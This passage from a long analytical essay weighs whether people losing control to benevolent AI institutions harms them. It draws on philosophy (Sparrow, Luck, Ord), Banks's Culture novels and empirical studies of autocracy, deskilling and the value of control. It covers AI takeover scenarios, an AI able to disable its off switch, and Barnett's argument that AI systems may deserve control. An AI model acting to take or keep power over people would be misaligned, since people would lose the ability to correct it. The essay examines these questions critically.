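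Elon Musk also compared future humans to pets that year, in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Motherboard quoted him as saying that if a digital superintelligence began rapidly improving itself, people would be "like a pet labrador if we're lucky". In the transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he then worries about the goal such a system would pursue. If told to maximise human happiness, it might kill everyone who was unhappy and inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin. Every survivor would then report being happy, so the example is also an objection to a crude welfare-based definition of misalignment.

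Musk's more recent remarks are closer to the worked case. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview The Economist published in July, he predicted an "age of amazing abundance" and said that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He had long warned that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October he was describing that role as a possible success.

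快科技's Chinese-language article *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) describes an interview, broadcast on 20 October, in which Musk also compared future humans to chimpanzees. He suggested that chimpanzees can't give people orders, but people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and an AI might have just as little interest in controlling people. He hopes that a curious, truth-seeking AI would want to see humanity continue.

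A wild chimpanzee is more independent than a Labrador, but nobody looks after it. Chimpanzees are endangered largely because people cleared their forests and hunted them, though hardly any of those people wanted to rule them. Under an indifferent AI, people could likewise lose their welfare along with their control. The pet comparison fits the fictional country better because its citizens are doing well.

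### Sparrow's argument about friendly masters

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who applied the idea of non-domination to friendly AI, asks whether Minsky's lucky outcome would really be lucky. The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of premises. Put a little more simply, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
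3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate them.
4. So they should not want such an AI to exist.

Few people deny that freedom is worth wanting, and Pettit thinks justice and democracy depend on it. On his account, freedom requires non-domination, so even a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes isn't free.

Most of Sparrow's argument aims to show that a friendly AI would dominate people. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no reliable control over it, even if it is neither random nor unkind. Hardly anyone doubts that a superintelligent AI could interfere, so the argument depends on whether its friendliness would give people that control.

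Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligence might rule people without dominating them. It might interfere only when this was in their interests, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and would still be a dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since a government that answers to its citizens can rule without dominating them. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

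Engineers might also try to build an AI that could not want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he isn't sure whether such a system would be a genuine agent. He then borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

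If Sparrow is right, making AI friendly would not make the outcome acceptable, and researchers should reconsider whether to pursue superintelligence at all. Luck compares the choice to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they will normally arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. Wozniak, who said that people would want to be "the family pet", presumably thinks the best outcome of superintelligence would be good.

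Luck notes that this reasoning assumes staying on the ground is no worse. A country whose rivals were about to build superintelligence might have no safe place to stay. Sparrow himself accepts that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should regard the prospect as a threat.

### Luck's reply

Luck tests the argument by putting God in the AI's place. Philosophers of religion have already spent well over a thousand years thinking about a being far more powerful and intelligent than people. Pettit himself wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. Luck uses Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action was best and have no irrational impulses to stop it from taking it, so it would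 also be perfectly good.

Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to this God. God's interference would be kind, but people could not control it. God might consult them, but they could never remove God from power or meet God as an equal. A perfectly good being also cannot want to do wrong, yet most believers consider God an agent, which weakens Sparrow's doubt about AI systems with built-in limits. Anyone who accepts his argument should apparently want God not to exist, so people who would like there to be a God have to reject one of its premises.

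Some philosophers would accept the first option. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote that he hoped there was no God because he didn't want the universe to be like that, so the comparison doesn't challenge his view.

Luck has a second argument that doesn't depend on God. Luck compares two futures in which a friendly AI gives people technologies that make them decadent and fearful, until they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to having it. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. That AI dominates people, but Luck thinks its future is clearly better. People should therefore want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

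Luck draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parents, whose power over their children nobody fully checks. Gheaus argues that removing this power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and of closeness with their parents, so parents should have only as much of it as is needed to avoid those losses. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. The good that domination does must also outweigh its harm. Someone should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

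Luck presents this as an objection to the premise that people should want to be free. If the premise means that freedom is one good among several, the two futures are consistent with it, since the people whom the AI stops have still lost some freedom. If it means that people should want as much freedom as possible, no matter what they give up for it, the two futures refute it. Sparrow needs the stronger meaning, because the weaker one shows only that AI rule has a serious drawback. The objection doesn't affect his claim that a friendly AI would dominate people, and Luck accepts that claim.

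The reply also does little to defend the fictional country's institutions. An AI that stops a war of extermination is protecting the victims, whereas a pet's owner mostly overrules the pet about its own life. Luck's ideal master would leave people as free as possible and intervene only to stop wrongs serious enough to justify it. A vote for home care seems closer to harsh scolding than to burning a child, and it is very unlikely that all of the 95 failed attempts in every 100 were atrocities. An AI that only kept the peace would come much closer to Luck's standard.

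### The humans of the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a civilisation in which many readers would happily live. Its people don't need money, live for centuries and do more or less as they please. Enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats, and are mostly fond of the people they look after. In the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless".

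Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of superintelligence, criticised this future in his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He objected that the Minds had become the main characters. People live well in the Culture, but its fate depends on beings so far above them that human contributions hardly matter. He did not accuse the Minds of cruelty or claim that the humans were miserable.

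Yudkowsky did not reject superintelligence, but he preferred that the first such system not be a person. It could work in the background while humans remained the main characters and became more capable at their own pace. This would avoid creating a superior class of beings, but it wouldn't by itself restore human control, since a system without consciousness could ignore a referendum as easily as a conscious one.

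Most people don't shape events now either, but those who do are human, and others can join together to resist or replace them. Even if all the humans in the Culture acted together, they would need the Minds to go along with their decisions.

### Complaints that kindness can and can't answer

People who dislike futures like this often have several complaints at once. Zhou, for example, objects to domination (he thinks nobody should ever hold absolute power), loss of significance (he rejects any future in which people become irrelevant), and loss of ability (he recalls writing that his artistic skills would always remain minimal, partly because of AI).

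A very kind AI could do more about people's loss of ability than about their other losses. It could teach them, hold back its help as a good piano teacher does, and leave them real work to practise on. Some skills might still fade if nobody needed them, even if the AI tried to preserve them.

Significance is harder to restore. In Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), the composer Ziller asks the Mind that runs his habitat whether it could write music as good as his, and it says it could. Ziller can still compose as well as before, but people no longer need him to. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and finds that other people have flown to the top. The climb may still have been worthwhile.

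A kind AI could leave some decisions to people, but these would matter only if bad choices had bad results. Suppose the health service lets voters choose home care, although more patients would die. If the service secretly prevents those deaths, the vote has changed less than voters think. Otherwise, the service is letting people die so that others can make a decision that counts. The AI could sensibly leave people the choices with lower stakes, such as how a city should look or what a school should teach. But it couldn't let humanity decide the biggest questions without letting humanity get them wrong. It could also persuade people that they mattered when they didn't, though that would be a version of the experience machine.

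An AI's kindness alone wouldn't end its domination of people. The AI would have to give up power, perhaps by accepting an off switch that people controlled and it couldn't later disable. Kindness might lead the AI to accept the switch, but the switch itself would make people free. If the AI could take its power back whenever it liked, people would be in the same position as Pettit's horse. Much therefore depends on whether people can constrain a system far more intelligent than they are. They can constrain governments and armies much stronger than any individual, but those consist of other people, who can refuse orders.

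### Lost potential

Some researchers think a future like this could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it lived well. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia that people can never leave. Because he compares the future with what humanity could have achieved, a world can be better than today's and still count as a catastrophe.

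Suppose human civilisation is now worth 1 on some scale and would eventually have reached 100 under human direction, but AI systems instead keep it at 5 forever. Everyone in that future may be better off than people are today, but 95% of the potential value is lost. However, nobody knows how to estimate the 100. If people would have reached only 4 on their own, because of wars or bad government, the AI systems have improved matters.

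In some of Ord's dystopias, most people would like to change things but can't coordinate. In others, a small group forces its wishes on everyone else. In a third kind, people might be content with a world that falls far short of what they could have had, for instance because they had replaced themselves with machines that felt nothing. A society of humans who live like contented pets could be of this third kind.

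Ord writes that an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. He also accepts that people might be lucky and get a good outcome, so on his account loss of control is not a catastrophe by definition. The danger is that humanity's potential would depend on what the AI did, and people could not correct a mistake.

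The loss must also be permanent. The fictional country's control index could stay at 0.05 for a generation without destroying anyone's long-term potential if later generations could recover control or other countries never lost it. A supporter of the welfare-based definition can accept this, because the lost potential may consist mostly of good lives that nobody gets to live. She would still disagree with supporters of the control-based definition about whether losing control is bad in itself.

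### If other minds also count

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made the opposite case in a forum comment. He thinks humanity will probably be disempowered even if AI develops peacefully and under strict regulation, but he doesn't think this has to be bad. In his view, it seems bad mainly to people with a strong loyalty to their own species. He argues that if sophisticated AI systems count as people, they may deserve control over the future just as human children do.

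Barnett compares humans today with eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept their power for a few more decades by holding back industrialisation. But many aristocrats benefited from industrialisation as individuals, and some became industrialists themselves. Over time, they came to care more about other people's well-being than about their class's dominance. Barnett suggests that humans could benefit from AI in the same way, and might even join the AI systems by uploading their minds to computers. He admits that this view is extremely unpopular, but expects it to gain support.

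The analogy has a weakness. Aristocrats lost their privileges, but their descendants can still vote and can redirect a government about as well as anyone else. Their share of power fell from far more than equal to roughly equal, while citizens of the fictional country ended up with almost none. Parents also keep their votes when their children grow up.

Equal shares could still leave humans with very little power. In a country with 1,000 AI citizens for every human and one vote each, humans would cast about 0.1% of the votes. If referendum results were carried out, a control index might be high if it counted everyone's proposals but close to zero if it counted only those backed by humans. Supporters of a control-based definition would have to decide who counts as "people" before applying it there. The worked case doesn't raise this problem, because nothing in it indicates that the country's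 AI systems have interests of their own.

Barnett's argument depends on AI systems having such interests, and nobody has a reliable test for that. If they have none, humans would be giving up control for the sake of beings that gain nothing from it. If they do have them, Ord might partly agree with Barnett, because Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new moral agents that people create. A civilisation run by such agents could then fulfil humanity's potential even if the humans in one part of it lived as pets, still under a master.

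### Where the pet comparison fails

People have bred dogs over thousands of years to live with humans and depend on them. A Labrador turned loose in a forest would soon go hungry, so it loses little by being confined. Nobody has bred humans for dependence, so they would probably lose more by living this way. That could change over many generations if AI systems influenced who had children or how parents raised them. On StarTalk, just after Musk's remark about Labradors, Tyson suggested that the machines might keep the docile humans and breed from them.

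A dog also can't agree or refuse to be a pet. If people freely accepted an AI's rule, that rule would have a justification that no dog owner has, although the problems with permanent consent would remain. An AI that ruled without asking would be ignoring objections like Zhou's ("I do not consent"), which dogs can't make.

Finally, dogs have never governed themselves, but many of the fictional country's citizens can remember when most of their attempts at change succeeded. They are more like an adult under court-ordered guardianship, who used to run her own affairs and now has someone else running them, perhaps very well. In most countries, she can ask the court to end the arrangement. Even a dog has some outside protection, because the authorities can take it away from a cruel owner. In the fictional country, AI systems do most of the work of the courts too, so a citizen with a complaint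 about the institutions would have to take it to one of those institutions.

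## Whether welfare lasts once control is gone

Supporters of human control often predict that the fictional country's good years would end. They expect mistakes to last longer, since nobody could make the institutions correct them. They also expect institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience to have less reason to look after people, so that relative disempowerment becomes absolute. If they are right, the two definitions disagree only for a while, because institutions that nobody can redirect will eventually fail under the welfare-based definition too.

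A small calculation shows how mistakes could build up. Suppose the health service makes one serious mistake a year, and voters try once a year to reverse each mistake that still stands. If each attempt succeeds with probability k, the expected number of mistakes in force after t years is

(1 − (1 − k)^t) / k

With k at 0.60, the number levels off at about 1.7 within a few years. With k at 0.05, it reaches 4.5 after five years and 12.8 after twenty, and eventually approaches 20. To match the long-run level of 1.7 with k at 0.05, AI-run institutions would have to make a twelfth as many mistakes, which they might manage if they were much better at the job.

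The service might also catch its own mistakes. If it independently found and reversed half of them each year, a mistake would last 1.25 years on average under the old level of control and 1.9 years under the new one. Voters therefore matter most for mistakes the service can't recognise, such as a model of patients' wishes that leaves out being at home with family. Because these mistakes build up slowly, twenty good years are weaker evidence than they seem that the next twenty will be good.

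### Growth under democracies and autocracies

No country has yet been run by AI, so the evidence comes from people living under human rulers they could not remove. Some commentators think such rulers can do better than democracies. ProMarket (2018), an economics publication, quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who saw great advantages in one-party rule when it is "led by a reasonably enlightened group of people". The case for a benevolent AI government is similar, except that the ruler would be better informed.

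Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tested the idea on countries between 1960 and 2010. Simple comparisons mislead because countries often become democratic after an economic slump, and the recovery then looks like a benefit of democracy. The economists therefore adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics and its recent path of GDP. They also compared countries that democratised with countries that had not, but whose recent GDP made democratisation about as likely (Equitable Growth, *Morning Must-Read*). As a further check, they used regional waves of democratisation, because a revolution can spread from a neighbour for reasons unrelated to a country's own economy.

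All three methods gave similar results. Over roughly thirty years, becoming a democracy raised a country's GDP per person to about 20% above what it would otherwise have been. But when Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu pooled 84 studies in 2008, they found no direct effect of democracy on growth, though they found indirect benefits through education and political stability.

Even if the 20% estimate is right, it does not show that welfare falls when control disappears. Spread over thirty years, it comes to about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. If AI raised the fictional country's growth from 2% to 5% and the loss of control then cost it 0.6 points, incomes would still grow by 4.4% a year. People would be poorer than they could have been, but no welfare indicator would show the loss because incomes would keep rising.

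Averages also hide how much autocracies differ. In 2002, the economists Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and that an autocracy's growth also varies more from year to year. The fastest-growing and slowest-growing countries both tend to be autocracies. South Korea grew very fast under Park Chung-hee, while Zaire became much poorer under Mobutu Sese Seko.

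Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in 2005 that individual rulers cause part of this spread. They studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed markedly after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they detected no such effect when a democratic leader died. Elections and courts seem to limit how much growth depends on the person in charge.

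Autocrats' economic successes may also be smaller than they look. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. At that rate, reported growth of 5% would mean actual growth of about 3.7%.

### Famines and who has to answer for them

Amartya Sen's best-known argument for democracy concerns disasters more than growth. He observed that no functioning democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine. A famine in China killed tens of millions of people between 1958 and 1961, and for about three years the government kept the policies that had caused it. No opposition party could attack those policies, and no newspaper could report the deaths. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and by Sen's account the government believed it had 100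 million tonnes more grain than it did.

India had severe food shortages after independence but no famine on that scale. During the 1973 drought, for example, the state of Maharashtra quickly created temporary jobs for about five million people so they could buy food. Sen attributes the difference partly to the information a free press supplies and partly to elections, which give a government a strong reason to act.

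Critics have named possible exceptions, including Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though whether these count depends on the definitions of a major famine and a functioning democracy. Sen himself identified a more important limit. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause as many extra deaths about every eight years as the whole Chinese famine. Indian voters punished governments for famines but tolerated chronic hunger, so control seems to protect people best against sudden, visible failures.

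An AI-run food ministry would probably not repeat the Chinese government's mistake about the harvest, because it could measure grain supplies with satellites and warehouse sensors instead of relying on frightened officials. That would replace much of the information the press provides in Sen's account, but not the incentive to act on it. Even with accurate information, the ministry would feed hungry people only if it already aimed to or if someone could make it do so.

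### States that live on oil

Rentier states are a closer analogy to AI-run institutions. As Kulveit and colleagues explain, a government that collects little tax gives people less reason to get involved in politics, and it can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. But in a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing resource wealth to make them more autocratic.

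Citizens' welfare varies widely among oil-rich countries, whatever oil does to democracy. Equatorial Guinea has earned a fortune from oil since the 1990s under a president who took power in 1979, yet its life expectancy is still only in the sixties. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its voters kept control of the money. The United Arab Emirates counts against the idea that powerless people end up badly off. Its citizens can't vote their rulers out, but the country ranked just above the United States in the United Nations' 2025 Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

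The Emirates and a few of their neighbours have kept welfare high and control low for about half a century. This is the best historical evidence that a country like the fictional one could last. But citizens make up only around a tenth of the Emirates' population, so few people share the oil money, and migrants with far fewer rights do most of the work. The rulers still need those migrants, soldiers, and the support of powerful families.

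Rulers also have reason to fear their subjects. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion for jobs, housing and benefits. Saudis had little formal control over their government, but the possibility of revolt still gave them influence. An institution that no revolt could threaten would not have had this reason to spend the money.

### The nursing-home experiments

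Losing control might also harm people directly, even if the institution kept treating them well. In the 1970s, psychologists looked for this effect in nursing homes, where residents have comfort and care but few decisions to make.

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) compared two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents they were responsible for themselves, offered them choices and gave each a plant to look after. On the other, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff watered the plants. Residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being.

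Eighteen months later, the researchers reported that 7 of these 47 residents had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the comparison group. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* calls this lower death rate the key finding. A gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, according to a standard chi-squared test. The researchers later corrected their calculation and called the result "only marginally significant", in a passage quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*.

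The study was even smaller than those counts suggest. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. The researchers assigned the treatments at random to whole floors, so a kinder nurse on the fourth floor could have produced the same difference. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a later study, was smaller still, with two groups of 14.

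In a 1976 experiment by Richard Schulz, students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. Schulz split the roughly 40 participants into four groups of about ten. The first group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, the third received surprise visits, and the fourth received none.

Residents who controlled the visits did better than those who had surprise visits or none, but residents who only knew the schedule did just as well. This result favours the welfare-based definition. If most of the benefit comes from predictability, an AI-run health service could provide the same benefit by announcing its plans early and keeping to them.

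Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents two to three and a half years after the visits stopped. Residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two groups had stayed fairly stable. The researchers had apparently harmed some people by giving them something good and then taking it away. Langer and Rodin's residents kept much of their improvement, perhaps because the administrator had told them they were responsible for their own lives, and they could go on believing this after the experiment.

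The decline among Schulz's residents may not apply to the fictional country, even though its citizens also had control and lost it. The residents lost their visitors too, so nobody can tell how much of their decline came from losing control, while in the country the good results continue. The experiments also concerned control over one's own day, which the country's citizens still have. None of these studies tested what happens when people lose a share in collective decisions.

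### Whether people could take the work back

Welfare might recover from a bad period if people could resume control when they needed it, but enough people would have to be able to do the work, or at least judge it. Recent experiments suggest that AI assistance can weaken these abilities, though their results differ on how much and for how long.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant available before the researchers removed it without warning. On three further problems, these participants got 57% right and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%.

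Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weaker participants, since AI help could hide a lack of skill. They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points (71% for people who had used AI, against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again did worse (76% against 89%) and skipped more.

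People who had asked the AI for answers did worst in the second experiment, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect who they were more than how they used it. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but participants used AI for only about ten or fifteen minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. They also had no money at stake, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant.

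Evidence from trained professionals is more relevant to a health service. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, then used it only on some days. The researchers looked only at 1,443 examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the following months.

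The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme during the study, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and some decline was likely there anyway. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

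Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the doctors used AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
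|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have relied on the AI while still using it on other days, and that this effect fades once the AI is gone. That would be encouraging for anyone hoping to take work back from AI systems. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss.

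In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) also found no decline in unassisted examinations in a three-year study of 4,712 patients at a single centre. Doctors there used AI in some rooms and not in others, much as the Polish doctors used it on some days and not on others, so Pedersen and colleagues' explanation may be incomplete. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's team said that studies of skill loss differ too much for definite conclusions.

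All these doctors had learned to examine patients without AI, and most still did so regularly. Officials who joined the fictional country's health service in year fifteen may never have written a plan themselves, and would then have no old skill to recover. The Norwegian results suggest that working beside an AI may not teach the skill either, since the less experienced doctors' improvement largely disappeared once they no longer had the system. A country could guard against this by having some officials write plans unaided every year, as pilots practise flying by hand. But if its institutions no longer responded to people, someone would have had to set this up before people lost control.

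### What history can say about AI-run institutions

Every ruler in the historical evidence needed people to work, fight or pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. They add that even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their workers, which helped both countries become democracies within about two generations. AI-run institutions might not need people in this way, so even the often bad record of autocracies may be too hopeful a guide to how such institutions would treat people.

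In another respect, the history of autocracy may be too pessimistic a guide to AI rule. Mobutu stole enormous sums, and many autocrats have wrecked their economies to reward supporters or weaken rivals. A benevolent AI would have no family to enrich and perhaps no fear of losing office. It would not need an outside incentive to serve people, because it would already want to. Defenders of AI rule can fairly say that rulers like Mobutu are little evidence of how such an AI would govern.

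The Chinese famine is harder to dismiss. The country's leaders had a mistaken plan and bad information, and nobody could make them stop, but they were not acting out of greed or trying to starve anyone. A benevolent ruler would not harm people for personal gain but could still harm them by mistake. Better information would help an AI government make fewer mistakes, although ministries using copies of the same system might all make the same mistake at once.

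Human rulers also die, so people who cannot remove a bad ruler can at least outlive him. Mao Zedong's death in 1976 opened the way to the reforms that made China much richer, and Jones and Olken found that a new autocrat can change a country's course considerably. An AI-run institution could last indefinitely, and if it were replaced, its successor might be a system it had trained.

The evidence better supports the claim that losing control puts welfare at risk than the prediction that welfare will decline. Losing control probably makes very bad outcomes more likely and longer-lasting, so even a strict supporter of the welfare-based definition has a reason to want people to keep some control as insurance. The well-off Gulf states make it hard to claim that powerless people must end up poor or sick, but they do not show that citizens would stay well off under rulers who needed no one, because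 no such rulers have existed.

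## Whether people value control apart from its results

Some people want control over institutions only as insurance against bad government, and would not want it if good government were certain. Others might want a say even if it never improved the results. The more people there are in the second group, the more the fictional country's ignored referendums count as a harm under a definition based on satisfied desires.

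Control and good results usually occur together, so asking people directly doesn't show very well whether they value control for itself or for its results. Economists have instead tried to hold the results fixed and see whether people will still pay to make the decision themselves.

### Paying to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people play a game in pairs. One player in each pair held the right to choose a project that would pay both of them if it succeeded. She could keep this right or pass it to her partner. Whoever ended up with it chose the project and paid for the effort that made success more likely. Before learning what her partner would do, the first player named the lowest level of effort from her partner at which she would give up the right.

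At exactly that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away. Each option was then a lottery with known prizes and odds. Later in the session, the economists measured how much certain money each lottery was worth to her with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the lottery from giving up the decision about 17% more, so they had been willing to give it up only when doing so paid better than keeping it. A large majority of participants behaved this way, and higher stakes did not remove the effect. Attitudes to risk can't easily explain it, since the same person valued both lotteries.

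In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting on themselves to answer one quiz question correctly and betting on a partner to answer a different one. Participants also estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. Based on these estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. For example, someone who thinks she has a 55% chance of answering correctly and her partner a 60% chance, but bets on herself, gives up about 8%.

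The estimates matter because people tend to overrate themselves, so a bet on oneself might reflect only overconfidence. An earlier version, also titled *The Control Premium*, found that participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would be. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34% of it could come only from a preference for control. The preference is real but modest, and in most decisions people chose as they would have if they cared only about money.

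It is less clear what they were paying for, since pride in getting an answer right or a dislike of depending on a stranger would produce the same bets. According to *Don't patronize me!*, an article on the wish to be the author of one's own results, Neri and Rommeswinkel found in 2014 that people are averse to interference, meaning they prefer others not to affect their payoff. This preference is close to the complaint of someone who accepts non-domination. It also suggests that people might mind being overruled by an AI-run health service more than they would mind bad luck that left them equally powerless.

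The same article cites a more awkward finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They asked people to forecast students' test results and offered them an algorithm that forecast better than they did. Fewer than half chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about seven in ten did when they could adjust each forecast by only two percentile points. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. People seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. An AI-run ministry that let voters move a few clinics each year might satisfy most of that desire while the AI still made every important decision.

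All these people were deciding alone, but the control index measures what people can do together. In the few experiments on groups, teams that reached agreement smoothly valued holding the decision far less than individuals do, and often researchers could not detect that they valued it at all. Teams that quarrelled over the decision placed a very high value on holding it. A country of millions with contested referendums is presumably more like a quarrelling team, but nobody has tested groups close to that size.

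Taken at face value, the laboratory premiums are too small to outweigh the fictional country's gain. Its outcome index rose from 0.60 to 0.80, so going back would lower the index by a quarter. Someone willing to give up 15% of 0.80 to regain control would accept an index of 0.68 but not 0.60. I would not put much weight on this, though.

An index of national welfare is not the same as money, and losing a bet on a quiz question is very different from losing the power to change a government.

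### Votes and happiness in Switzerland

Hedonists need different evidence, because on their view control adds to welfare only if it makes people feel better. The best-known study of this question comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. In 2000, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents. After adjusting for income, employment and other personal circumstances, they found that when a canton scored one point higher, the share of people who gave their lives the highest rating was about 2.8 percentage points larger.

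To test whether referendums make people happier only by producing better government, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal governments but can't vote in these referendums. Foreigners gained considerably less than citizens, though better government alone should have helped both equally. The economists attributed the difference to "procedural utility", the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made rather than from its results.

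The finding has not held up well. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy than German-speaking ones, and people in different language regions may answer questions about happiness differently. In 2008, David Dorn, Justina Fischer and colleagues used newer survey data, took account of language and religion, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter reached a similar conclusion about happiness in 2012, although they did find a link between direct democracy and satisfaction with democracy.

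Even the original result would be weak evidence about the effects of a fall in control from 0.60 to 0.05, because every Swiss canton is a democracy whose voters can replace the government. But if large differences in voting rights go with only small differences in life satisfaction, the fictional country's statisticians could easily record rising satisfaction while control fell that far.

### Approval from people who let AI decide

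Satisfaction can also be high because people like handing over their decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, has the largest body of evidence on this. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an AI doesn't count by itself, so someone who understands her situation and knowingly lets an assistant choose her route home is not disempowered.

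The definition also differs a lot from a lack of control as the control index measures it. A citizen who knows exactly what the health service is doing, judges it by her own values and votes accordingly is not situationally disempowered, even if the service ignores her. The study therefore bears more on whether people's approval is a good guide to their welfare than on whether they would miss having a say in government.

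The researchers had AI models classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In the severe cases, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might hand over moral judgments or decisions across much of her life. Anthropic gives these rates for severe potential:

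| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

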